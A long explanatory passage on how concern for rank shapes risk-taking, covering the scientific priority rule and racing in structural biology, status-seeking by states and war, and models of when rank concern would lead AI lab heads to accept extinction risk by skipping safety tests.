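The priority rule is milder in practice than it is usually described. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams of structural biologists who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. They were nearly 20% less likely to publish it in a top journal, according to a summary by iSchools, an association of university departments.

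*Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* lists curiosity and outside demand for results, alongside reputation, as motives for scientists. Someone who enjoys being first and someone who needs a grant will often make the same choices, so most of the models below apply to both.

### How the rule spreads scientists over different approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a desire for credit can lead scientists to divide their efforts sensibly. Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among research programmes.

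Suppose two scientists are working on the same problem. Method A has a 60% chance of solving it, and method B has an independent 50% chance. If a method works, it works for everyone who uses it, and all users are equally fast. The chance that at least one of the scientists solves the problem is 60% if both use A, and 80% if one uses A and the other uses B.

If everyone who found the solution received full credit, both scientists would choose A. Under the priority rule, each would have only a 30% chance of being first if both chose A. A scientist who switched to B would have a 35% chance, made up of the 20% chance that only B works plus half of the 30% chance that both methods work. One scientist therefore switches, which makes the problem more likely to be solved.

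The rule does not always provide enough encouragement. The table compares what happens when one scientist switches to B.

| Chance that B works | Chance of a solution | Switcher's chance of being first | Other scientist's chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% → 80% | 30% → 35% | 30% → 45% |
| 30% | 60% → 72% | 30% → 21% | 30% → 51% |

In the second row, a solution would still be more likely if one scientist switched away from method A, but neither wants to switch. Most of the benefit would go to the rival, who would no longer have to share the method.

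### Projects that are too alike or too risky

Dasgupta and Maskin generalise this problem. In their model, two research teams each choose a project with a result of uncertain quality. Society benefits only from the better result. The team that produces it receives its full value, and the other team receives nothing. If a team chooses an approach less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed when that team fails. Society gains from this but the team does not, so the two projects end up too similar.

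Merton observed that scientists often make the same discovery independently. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that this doesn't by itself prove that research is too similar, because some duplication is unavoidable when several teams try promising ideas. But they conclude that there is too much duplication, writing that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!"

This result depends on unusual projects having some disadvantage, such as a higher cost or lower odds of success. If they had none, the teams would choose different projects anyway. Other models of competition between firms give different answers. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society cares about similarity as such. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that more intense competition increases the variety of projects.

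Dasgupta and Maskin also argue that teams can take too much risk. In their example, one team has a project whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Its rival can choose a project with the same range or one with the same average but a range of 3 to 6. The expected values are as follows.

| Rival's project | Rival's reward | First team's reward | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
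| 4 to 5 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| 3 to 6 | 2.61 | 2.28 | 4.89 |

The riskier project benefits society because only the better result counts, so a bad one does no harm. But it benefits the rival by 0.28 and society by only 0.22. The first team loses the other 0.06, because it still wins half the time but now loses more often when its own result is good. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, society would be worse off, but the rival would still choose it because it ignores the first team's loss, just as the gambler in Robson's model ignores losses to others.

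The bias towards risk exists only if the probability of a result does not fall too quickly as its quality rises. When outstanding results are very rare, the bias can reverse and teams can take too little risk. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee likewise found that the gap between the level of risk that is best for firms and the level that is best for society depends on skewness. Since a few scientific papers receive far more citations than the rest, it is unclear which bias applies to science.

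### Why scientists may take too little risk

Funding agencies usually complain that scientists are too cautious. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) attributes this caution to the difficulty of observing how hard scientists work. A project may fail because it was ambitious or because the scientist was lazy, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Rewarding success makes scientists work harder, but it also leads them to choose projects that are likely to succeed.

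To see the conflict, suppose a scientist with logarithmic utility can choose a safe project with a 90% chance of success or a risky one with a 30% chance. Success on the safe project pays $100,000. A scientist who does no work is certain to fail. The table shows how the scientist's incentives change with the income from failing.

| Income after failure | Payment for risky success that would make the risky project as attractive | Gain from working on the safe project instead of idling |
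|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $625,000 | $51,000 |
| $80,000 | $156,000 | $18,000 |

When scientists have little protection against failure, the prize for succeeding at a risky project has to be more than six times the prize for succeeding at a safe one. Better protection makes the risky project much easier to reward, but it also removes most of the reason to work. *The optimal management of research portfolios* uses a similar argument to recommend that research managers be cautious. Risky projects are harder to monitor, so a manager who looks only at their costs and benefits will fund too many of them.

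Caution could spread even if scientists did not choose it. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a community in which laboratories that earn more credit are more likely to pass on their approach. Given enough time, either all the laboratories become cautious or all of them take risks. They end up taking risks more often when a risky success brings more credit. If risky work is hard to fund or publish, it earns less credit and is more likely to die out.

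There is some evidence that reviewers penalise novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) examined which chemicals biomedical papers connected, and treated new connections as riskier than familiar ones. Scientists passed up most opportunities for risky work, but they took more risk than they would have if they only wanted to maximise citations. Highly cited papers and papers by winners of 137 different prizes contained more new connections. This fits the idea that people take risks to reach the very top, but a sample of prizewinners leaves out scientists who took the same risks and failed, so the same pattern could appear even if risk-taking harmed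 the average career.

In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two sources of funding for American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tolerated early failure and judged its researchers over a long period, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) judged them over shorter periods and was less forgiving. Howard Hughes researchers produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants, and were more likely to explore new topics. Tolerance of failure may not be the only reason, because the institute also gives its researchers more freedom and may select people with bolder plans.

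### Rushing to publish

Choosing a risky project is different from rushing a sound one. A risky project can fail even if the scientist works carefully, while rushing makes the scientist more likely to be first but the result less reliable.

Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015), in *Researcher’s Dilemma*, model the decision about when to publish. Two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random time and keep it secret while they improve it. The first to publish gets the credit and the other gets nothing. Neither knows whether the other has started. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ and a paper is worth L(m) after m months of improvement, each researcher publishes when

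L′(m) / L(m) = λ

The left side is the proportional gain from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the risk that the rival will publish in the meantime.

For example, let L(m) be m × e^(−m/24), which is highest after 24 months. A researcher with no rival would wait that long. If λ is 1/12, meaning that a breakthrough takes a year on average, each researcher publishes after eight months, when the paper has 65% of its maximum value. If λ doubles, they publish after less than five months, at 45% of the maximum. Researchers who get better at having ideas can therefore produce worse papers. Getting better at developing ideas has the opposite effect, because it makes waiting more worthwhile.

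A more cautious researcher publishes even sooner. If utility is the square root of the paper's value, the wait in the first case falls from eight months to less than five. Publishing early can be the cautious choice for the researcher because it protects against coming second, while much of the risk of error falls on the people who rely on the paper.

Charles Darwin wanted to publish a complete account of natural selection, but in 1858 he received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace with much the same theory. Darwin decided to publish a short sketch rather than finish the full account first, and the Linnean Society heard both men's papers that July.

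### What racing does to protein structures

Hill and Stein tested whether competition lowers quality in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the result. It also provides objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the data can show and how well the proposed structure fits the data.

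The study covers 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if another team had already deposited a nearly identical protein when the winner's version became public. But scientists decide how fast to work based on the competition they expect, which may differ from the competition they actually face. Because important proteins should attract more rivals, Hill and Stein also estimated each protein's potential. They used facts known in advance, such as its type, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations it would attract.

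| Comparison | Chance of a race | Time to complete | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-potential and low-potential proteins | 3.8 points higher | About 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the difference found in public consortia | Not estimated | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and non-human proteins | 3.3 points higher | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

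Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, since important proteins might be harder to solve, and this reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The public consortia in the second row, whose mission was to map a wide range of proteins, published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other researchers. If difficulty explained the whole quality gap, the gap should have been as large for the consortia. The human proteins in the third row attract more competition because of their medical uses, although they are no more complex.

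In the direct comparison, structures that were actually in a race took about five months less to complete, but their quality was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein attribute the quality result to their imprecise measure of races, which cannot capture the rivals that scientists feared. The evidence that competition lowers quality therefore depends on the indirect comparisons in the table.

A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that a rival was probably working on it. The group with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who thought they had no rival. The first group's score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower, so they mostly expected to save time in other ways. Hill and Stein found broadly similar results among 8,237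 researchers in several fields, although fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted completed the survey.

Some of the haste may be a mistake. iSchools describes another survey, in which 877 structural biologists overestimated both the likelihood of losing a race to be first and the penalty for losing.

About 35% of the structures from outside the consortia lacked the detail that drug designers need. Later teams made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start again. If a rushed structure takes six months and a careful one takes a year, rushing first and correcting later takes 18 months of work instead of 12. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including those that brought no improvement. Neither figure includes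 the harm from waiting an average of 3.1 years for a better version, or the benefit of having a rough one sooner.

### Reducing haste without losing variety

Some journals now promise to treat a paper that comes second the same as one that comes first. This reduces the reward for rushing, but it may also reduce the variety of research. In the earlier example with odds of 60% and 50%, one scientist switches to method B only if coming second earns less than a third as much credit as coming first. If it earns more, both stay with A.

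Structural biologists once had an informal rule that avoided this problem. Growing a usable protein crystal depends heavily on luck, so it helps to have several teams trying, while working out the structure afterwards depends more on patience. Once a team announced that it had grown a crystal, other teams usually left that protein alone, so the first team could work out the structure without hurrying. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

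## States that take risks for status

Governments compete for recognition too, and some political scientists think this makes them more willing to risk war. In March 2018, for example, Russian president Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Neither changed the strategic balance, because Russia could already destroy any attacker. Barry O'Neill suggests that Putin probably wanted the weapons for prestige and status (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, 2019).

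A state's status is its standing on attributes that other states value, as those states recognise it. Status depends on shared beliefs, whereas power is the ability to bring about an outcome. A secret weapon can give a state power but no status, because other states don't know about it. A reputation for resolve is a belief, based on a state's past conduct, that it will not back down.

Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) explain in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* that other states often give way to a high-status state without a fight because they expect it to stand firm. This deference brings security and wealth, so status between states is partly a rank prize. Leaders may also want status for its own sake, but Dafoe and colleagues consider it largely futile to separate the two motives, because even a leader who sacrifices money or security for status may expect to regain them later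 through greater deference.

### Measuring status by embassies

Researchers cannot observe shared beliefs about status directly, so many count the diplomats a country receives. Earlier studies compared this count with military and industrial strength, and asked whether a mismatch led to war. Renshon (2017) reports in the introduction to *Fighting for Status* that their results were mixed. Michael Wallace found that wider mismatches were followed by more war 15 years later. James Lee Ray found no relationship among European powers, and Maurice East found less conflict when mismatches were wider. The studies covered different countries and periods, so their findings may not contradict each other.

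Renshon refined the count by giving more weight to diplomats from high-status states, using the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. He also used the pattern of diplomatic ties to sort states into comparison groups, since Mongolia is unlikely to compare itself with the United Kingdom.

The method sometimes produces odd results. Robert Trager, another contributor to Levy and colleagues' discussion, points out that the data for 1817 rank Bavaria first in the world and England fifth. England had just played a leading part in the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe, while Bavaria had barely participated. The method also places Prussia only among the German states, although Prussia was competing for influence with the great powers.

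Renshon accepts that assigning each state to a single group is a significant weakness, because a state may care most about a group it has not yet joined. Jack Levy and Andrew Greve argue, for example, that Japan fought its neighbour China in 1894–95 mainly to get European states to recognise it as a great power.

Diplomatic ties seem to measure something besides power. Marina Duque's book measures status by the network of embassies, and Krakowski observes in a note on it that equally powerful states can receive very different recognition. Yu (2025), in *Remeasuring Status*, combines diplomatic ties with material capabilities and membership of institutions. A combined measure may describe status more fully, but it makes the effects of status harder to separate from those of power.

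### States with less status than they expect

Renshon argues that a state becomes dissatisfied when it receives less recognition than it thinks it deserves. He calls the shortfall a status deficit and measures it as the difference between a state's rank in material capabilities and its rank in diplomatic recognition. A state that is second of five in capabilities but fourth in recognition has a deficit of two places. In Renshon's theory, such states fight to change how others rank them, because a war is public and dramatic enough to make others revise their beliefs. Earlier writers thought these states lashed out in frustration.

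Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, found that both starting a conflict and winning one were followed by higher status over the next five and ten years. States with larger status deficits were also more likely to start wars and militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force. Deficits measured within a state's own comparison group predicted conflict better than deficits measured in the worldwide ranking.

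Among major powers, where one might expect the link to be strongest, status deficits within the comparison group had no apparent effect on whether states started disputes. Trager also notes that the data show no effect for any group before the First World War, when historians usually think states cared most about status. Renshon maintains that the effect does not differ significantly between periods. Both claims can be true if the early estimate is imprecise, but then the data offer little support for the theory in that period.

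Trager suggests that growing power, rather than the deficit, might explain the results. If the state in the example rises from second to first in capabilities while its recognition stays the same, its deficit grows from two places to three. It may then start a dispute simply because it is stronger.

The same problem affects Renshon's finding that dissatisfied states tend to attack states with less power but more status. When the example state is second in capabilities and fourth in recognition, three of its four possible targets are weaker and three have higher status. At least two targets must therefore be both weaker and higher in status, so the state would often attack one of them even if it chose at random.

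Starting a dispute does not show that a state likes risk. Dissatisfied states in Renshon's data choose relatively weak opponents, and he estimates that conflict raises their status on average. A cautious state might accept a bet on those terms. To show that concern for status makes states less cautious, a study would have to find that it leads them to accept worse odds than they otherwise would.

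### Officials who feared losing status

*Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon, 2015) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Renshon recruited 77 senior officials and military officers from an executive course at Harvard, and 64 other adults from the Boston area with similar backgrounds. Each wrote for a few minutes about losing status at work, gaining it, or having an ordinary day. They then played a game in which they controlled half an island and had $10 in the form of 100 soldiers.

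On each turn, players could stop and keep the value of their remaining soldiers, or send up to 15 of them to fight for more territory. Anyone who captured the whole island would win $200. The computer then took its turn, and players always ended the round in a worse position than they started. Nobody won the prize, so those who kept playing lost money.

People who had written about losing status felt less respected and valued status more, but overall they did not spend significantly more on the game. After writing about a loss of status, people with little authority at work spent more than average and people with a lot of authority spent less. After the neutral essay, authority made no detectable difference.

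Renshon concludes that power protects people from the effects of a threat to their status. But he could not assign power at random, so the effect might come from some other trait of people who reach senior positions, although he controlled for several. The prize was money, which had nothing to do with the status that people had written about. The experiment therefore tests whether worrying about status affects later decisions, and only indirectly whether people gamble to regain status.

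If the result applies to governments, weak states should react most strongly to a threat to their status. Renshon notes that this fits his finding that status deficits are more strongly linked to war among small states. But a powerful country's leader can still feel weak, for example if they believe the country is in decline.

### Germany's search for recognition

Renshon's main historical case is Germany between 1897 and 1911. The country had grown quickly, and its leaders believed Britain and France were refusing to treat it as a world power. They built a large navy, pursued colonies of little value and risked war in two crises over Morocco, which Germany had no interest in acquiring.

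Renshon interprets these policies as attempts to force other states to recognise Germany's importance. German leaders were worried about status before they began to provoke crises, which makes it less likely that the crises caused the worry. Joslyn Barnhart adds that Germany revealed little about its military strength in Morocco, since it never used force, but showed that it was willing to run risks to have a say in world affairs.

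Germany's willingness to take risks for status had limits. In 1911–12 it gave up the naval race with Britain, moved money back to the army and temporarily improved relations. Levy therefore suggests the case could equally illustrate a great power unwilling to fight for status. Renshon's other cases include Britain's part in the Suez War of 1956 and Egypt's intervention in Yemen in 1962, in which both governments took risks to protect the status they had.

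### Ways to rise without fighting

Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, who study Russia and China, describe three ways for a state to improve its status. It can adopt the practices of the leading states in the hope of joining them, compete with them directly, or excel at something else. Norway, for example, has sought status through humanitarian work. Larson and Shevchenko interpret the Soviet Union's "new thinking" under Mikhail Gorbachev as another attempt to gain status this way.

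These options affect risk-taking because a state that can rise in another ranking has less reason to gamble in the one where it is behind. But as William Wohlforth, who also studies status and war, has argued, the theory does not reliably predict which option a state will choose. It can therefore explain almost any choice after the fact.

The leading states can also influence the choice. In *The Status of Status in World Politics*, MacDonald and Parent (2021) argue that researchers have blurred the difference between rank and membership of a group. A state can rise in a ranking only if another falls, but the existing great powers can admit a newcomer to their group and lose little themselves. MacDonald and Parent think researchers have therefore overlooked ways in which status can help states avoid conflict and cooperate.

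Governments may find such offers difficult to make. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* examines why the United States refused Japan's claims to equal status in the decades before the Second World War. It argues that governments may deny recognition because they fear that granting it would undermine ideas their domestic order depends on. They could then refuse a rising state even if recognition would make war less likely.

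### Status for audiences at home

A government can sometimes gain from claiming a status that other countries don't recognize. Beaumont (2025) argues in *Rational Illusions* that politicians and citizens develop their own theories of where their country stands, which can affect policy even if no other country shares them. When the British government was acquiring a new nuclear weapons system in the 2000s, it called itself a leader in nuclear disarmament. Few foreigners accepted this claim, but it helped the government justify the weapons to supporters who opposed them.

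People at home may also disagree about whether a risky policy has raised their country's status. Beaumont cites research by Jonathan Mercer on the Boer War of 1899–1902, in which Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa. Some members of the British elite thought winning a war so far away had raised Britain's status, while others thought its "uncivilized" methods had lowered it.

Leaders who seek status mainly for a domestic audience may not need to take much risk, because they can choose a ranking in which their country already does well. But the same audience can make it harder to back down from a dispute. Dafoe and colleagues discuss evidence that voters punish leaders who seem to damage the nation's honour or its reputation for resolve. A leader who expects this may prefer to continue a dangerous dispute.

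### Is status a cover for something else?

Some scholars doubt that status has any influence of its own. Clunan (2014), in *Why Status Matters in World Politics*, describes a traditional view in which material power, or material power that others accept as legitimate, explains conflict between major states. A state may demand respect only because it thinks respect will help it get safety or trade.

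Researchers often identify a status motive by ruling out material ones. Beaumont considers this reasonable when a state buys an aircraft carrier and leaves it to rust, but weak when a policy has several plausible explanations. The method also encourages researchers to choose the most extravagant cases, which cannot show how often status matters. Richard Ned Lebow classified the motives for wars since 1648 and judged status to be the main motive in 58% of the wars and security in 18%. Renshon suggests that even sympathetic readers may find this hard to believe.

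Leaders' own words are not decisive evidence of their motives either. In July 1914, Russia had to decide whether to support Serbia against Austria-Hungary and risk war with Germany. Its foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia failed to protect Serbia, it would "have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon treats this as evidence that Russian leaders were thinking mostly about status. Levy and William Mulligan conclude that the leaders were worried about the balance of power and Russia's reputation for resolve. In his report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov wrote a great deal about preventing Austrian domination of the Balkans but little about status.

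### What would separate the explanations

A state that expects to become weaker may fight a risky war because its chances will be worse later. This is a poor explanation for Russia's decision in 1914, since by Renshon's account Russia's chances would have been far better a year or two later. The explanation works only if Russia's leaders thought that giving way over Serbia would itself weaken the country, as Levy and Mulligan argue.

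Leaders may also gamble to stay in office. Suppose that settling a war would cost a country $10 billion and force its leader from office. Fighting on has a one-in-five chance of a victory worth $20 billion, which would keep the leader in office, and a four-in-five chance of a defeat that costs $50 billion. The country loses an average of $36 billion by fighting on, but the leader has no other chance of staying in power. Like a competitor who is far behind in a contest for a single prize, the leader is no worse off after a larger loss.

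Each explanation predicts different circumstances in which states will take risks.

| Motive for risking war | Where risk-taking should be greatest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | States with less recognition than they expect | Public recognition, even if the military balance stays the same |
| Fear of decline | States that expect to become weaker | A reliable guarantee of future security |
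| Reputation for resolve | States that expect further challenges | Fewer likely challengers, or a way to concede in secret |
| Staying in office | Leaders who would lose power by compromising | A safe way to leave office, or a successor who can blame the war on someone else |

Some evidence is consistent with states caring about their reputation for resolve. Allan Dafoe and colleagues report that states are more likely to resist threats from challengers that are nearby, powerful or historically aggressive, and which states may therefore face again. Dafoe also found that leaders' behaviour in conflicts early in their tenure fits a greater concern for reputation, which they have had less time to establish.

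The evidence on leaders' survival is mixed. According to Dafoe and colleagues, Sarah Croco found that the public punishes leaders more for failed wars they were responsible for starting. A new leader should then find it easier to withdraw from a war they inherited. But Richard Nixon, who became American president after promising to cut the country's losses in Vietnam, found it very difficult to stop escalating the war.

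The best test of the status explanation would be how states respond to recognition, but recognition rarely comes without other benefits. If rivals invite a dissatisfied state to join an important council, they give it both status and some influence over decisions that affect its security. Researchers would need to study honours that carry no such influence and predict in advance which states would value them.

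### How well the rank model fits

Robson's model assumes a large population, but among eight great powers, rising one place covers a seventh of the scale from last to first. A state may gain nothing from a modest success but rise a full place after a slightly larger one. The distance to the nearest rival therefore matters more than how the density of competitors changes across the distribution, and models of contests between a few competitors fit better.

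War also differs from a fair gamble because both sides usually lose something. Suppose three states have strengths of 100, 90 and 80, and a war costs the winner 15 and the loser 30. If the second state attacks the first and wins, it ends with 75 and the loser with 70, so the third state becomes the strongest. If the second state loses, it falls to last place. Winning could still raise its status if other states admired the victory itself, as Renshon's results suggest they might.

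In Robson's model, everyone also agrees about who is ahead. States often disagree about this, and Wohlforth argues that conflict over status is more likely when there are several great powers, because their order is less clear. A state may then fight to settle the order, a motive that the model leaves out. The size of the gaps in status may matter too. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were much closer to each other in status than either was to the third-ranked state. If leaders care about such gaps as well as rank, Robson's formula may wrongly predict who gambles.

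Robson's gamblers bear their own losses, but a leader may enjoy most of the prestige from a victory while soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses from a defeat. Renshon assumes that leaders care about status in the same way as the states they represent, but Kathleen Powers points out that his own account of Germany describes Kaiser Wilhelm II as fixated on personal prestige. Such a leader might accept a war that would lower the country's rank on average. The threat of punishment might deter a leader from starting a war, but once the war was going badly, it could give the same leader a reason to fight on.

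## When rank concern would justify a bet that could kill everyone

An extinction-level bet offers the actor a gain but carries some probability of killing everyone, including the actor. A leader who loses a war, by contrast, may survive it. Even people who don't care about rank might accept an extinction-level bet if the gain were large enough.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) calculates how much extinction risk a planner would accept for higher consumption. The planner decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending human life. Death has a utility of zero, and a year of life is worth six times what an average American consumes in a year. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, extra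 consumption soon adds little utility, and the planner accepts only a 4% or 2% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner never runs the AI in any of the three cases. In a second version, where all the risk comes at the start, the highest acceptable risks are 35% with logarithmic utility and 4.9% and 1.9% with risk aversion of 2 and 3. If the AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the last two limits rise to 29% and 26.5%, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does.

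### Adding rank to the calculation

Let u be the value of an actor's present life apart from rank, N their rank and α the weight they put on it. A prime marks the same quantity after a success. Refusing the bet is worth u + αN. If death counts as zero and p is the probability that everyone dies, accepting is worth (1 − p)(u′ + αN′). The two are equal when p is

p* = 1 − (u + αN) / (u′ + αN′)

and the actor accepts any smaller risk. Jones's cut-off for a single risk at the start has the same form without the rank terms.

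Suppose u is 10 and u′ is 11. Without rank concern, p* is 9.1%. The table shows p* with a light and a heavy weight on rank.

| Rank now → rank after success | p* with α = 1 | p* with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 1 | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| 0.5 → 1 | 12.5% | 28.6% |
| 0.9 → 1 | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 → 0.5 | 8.7% | 6.25% |

Rank concern raises the acceptable risk only if success improves the actor's rank by a larger proportion than it improves the rest of their life. Here the rest of life improves by 10%. Moving from a rank of 0.9 to first place is an 11% improvement, so rank concern hardly affects the actor's decision. It makes anyone who already ranks above about 0.91 more cautious.

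In the last row, success makes everyone richer without changing anyone's rank. The actor has a rank to lose by dying but none to gain by winning, so they accept less risk than someone who ignores rank. The bets in the first three rows appeal to someone who cares about rank because everyone shares the loss but not the gain.

A weight of 10 is extreme, because it implies that an actor in the middle would accept up to a 25% chance of death to come first, even if doing so made them no richer. With a weight of 1, they would accept up to 4.5%, which is still a lot to risk for rank alone.

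### Whom the actor wants to outrank

The acceptable risk also depends on the comparison group, so even a very rich and successful person could act like someone with almost nothing to lose. Suppose the head of an AI laboratory is richer than 99.9% of humanity, but the laboratory ranks third of five. With α at 10, the head would accept a 4.8% risk of extinction to come first among all people and a 28.6% risk to come first among the five laboratories. If the laboratory were last, the head would accept a 52.4% risk to come first among the five.

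Most other people could not gain rank from the bet. If one laboratory's success made its owners rich and raised everyone else's income by the same proportion, a person in the middle of the income distribution would stay there. With a strong concern for rank, they would accept at most a 6.25% risk of death. At a risk of 20%, the head of the third-placed laboratory would want to go ahead and the person in the middle would not, even if they had identical tastes and agreed about the danger.

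Coming first among laboratories would be worth less to the head if they would soon start comparing themselves with heads of government.

### What rank is worth when everyone is dead

These figures treat universal death as the loss of the actor's rank along with everything else. But Ray and Robson's convention gives everyone a rank of one half in a perfectly equal society, and the dead could be considered equal. If extinction counts as a tie, it is worth α/2, or 5 when α is 10, and the actor has less to fear from it:

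p* = (u′ + αN′ − u − αN) / (u′ + αN′ − α/2)

This raises the acceptable risk from 28.6% to 37.5% for the actor who goes from the middle to the top. For the actor who stays in the middle, it raises the acceptable risk from 6.25% to 9.1%, the same as without rank concern, because that actor now has a rank of one half whether they refuse the bet, win it or die. Their extra caution came entirely from the assumption that they would lose their rank if they died.

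Moving the zero point of the rank scale has the same effect. Running rank from −½ to ½ instead of from 0 to 1 doesn't change choices between ordinary gambles, because it subtracts the same amount from every outcome. It can change choices when one outcome is death, whose value stays fixed at zero. On the −½ to ½ scale, life in the middle is worth 10 and success is worth 16, which again gives 37.5%. The answer therefore depends on whether people in last place merely miss the pleasure of a high rank or suffer from a low one. Experiments in which players gamble for a few dollars cannot settle that, because both scales predict the same choices.

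If extinction counts as a tie, someone who cares only about rank gets one half from extinction and zero from last place. A person who was certain to stay last would therefore prefer everyone to die, as would anyone else who was certain to stay below the middle. Valuing life itself makes this preference less likely. If life apart from rank is worth 10, the person in last place prefers extinction only if α is above 20.

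This looks more like a defect of the model than a real preference. The convention of one half describes living people with equal wealth, and there are no ranks when nobody is alive. Relative deprivation has a similar problem. It falls to zero when nobody is left to be richer, so a person who cared only about deprivation would prefer extinction to any position below the top. Any theory in which people care only about comparisons has this problem, because it leaves out the value of being alive.

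Some people may want to bring everyone else down with them. An experimenter could look for a mild form of this by letting the player in last place wipe out everyone's winnings, including their own. That choice would be evidence of spite or a desire for equality, but it would be very different from choosing extinction.

People who want to be remembered have a reason to consider extinction worse than a death that others survive. Suppose the actor in the middle expects to be honoured after such a death, and values this at 5. They would accept up to a 37.5% chance of dying while others survive in order to come first, but only up to a 28.6% chance of extinction, because nobody would be left to honour them.

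Concern for descendants also makes people less willing to risk extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish their own death from human extinction, because both end their life. For someone who cares about their family, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, but Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

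Caring about family can reduce the influence of rank. Suppose that each year a person has a 1% chance of dying and humanity has a separate 0.1% chance of ending. A selfish person can expect to live about 91 years, while a family that replaces its dead can expect to last 1,000. Someone of middle rank values each year of the family's survival at 10, or 11 after a success, but enjoys their rank only while they are alive. With α at 10, they would accept a 12.2% risk of extinction to reach the top, compared with 28.6% for a selfish person. If their descendants inherited the rank and valued it equally, they would also accept 28.6%.

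### Two rivals with the same temptation

The gain in rank also depends on what rivals do. Suppose two companies are competing to build a powerful AI. The head of each values survival at 10 and coming first at an additional 5. Each company has an even chance of coming first, so each head values the contest at 12.5. The calculation is the same whether the extra 5 represents profit, power or the satisfaction of winning.

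One company can now raise its chance of coming first to 70% by skipping safety tests. If everyone survives, this raises the expected value for its head from 12.5 to 13.5. The head would therefore accept a chance of extinction of up to 7.4% (1 − 12.5/13.5). If the other company does the same, both are back to an even chance of coming first, and everyone faces both risks. If each risk is 7.4% and the two are independent, the total chance of extinction is 14.3%, and the expected value for each head falls to 10.7.

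A smaller risk creates a stronger trap. The next table gives the value to one head when skipping the tests adds a 5% risk of extinction.

| This company | Rival keeps its tests | Rival skips its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its tests | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Skips its tests | 12.8 | 11.3 |

Each head does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither skips them than if both do. The first company to skip its tests gains about 0.3, while its rival loses about 1.6.

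The heads would accept slightly more risk to catch up than to get ahead. If the rival has already skipped its tests, a head would find it worthwhile to do the same up to an added risk of 8%. If the risk is between 7.4% and 8%, neither would go first, but each would follow the other. An assurance that the rival will keep its tests would then be enough to stop the contest from becoming more dangerous. Below 7.4%, each would be tempted to skip its tests even with that assurance, so they would need an agreement that penalised cheating.

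The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He begins with a 1969 magazine report on why ice hockey players went bareheaded. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others were vain or feared ridicule. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players left to themselves skated without helmets but almost always voted for a helmet rule in secret ballots. If everyone goes bareheaded, nobody has an advantage and everyone is in more danger. A bareheaded player takes most of the added risk himself, whereas a company that skips its tests endangers its rival and everybody else.

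Someone who gives up income for a safer job falls behind others, but a rule that requires everyone to make the same sacrifice leaves their order unchanged. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (Sunstein and Frank, 2000) argues that American regulators therefore undervalue safety. It proposes raising the value the government placed on preventing one death from about $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million. Critics replied that there was no good reason to believe relative position affected such decisions.

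### Equally dead whoever causes it

In May 2025, contributors to an online forum debated whether AI companies face this kind of trap. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, had argued that everyone might privately want to slow down, but nobody wanted to do so while others pulled ahead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the smartest people in almost every field.

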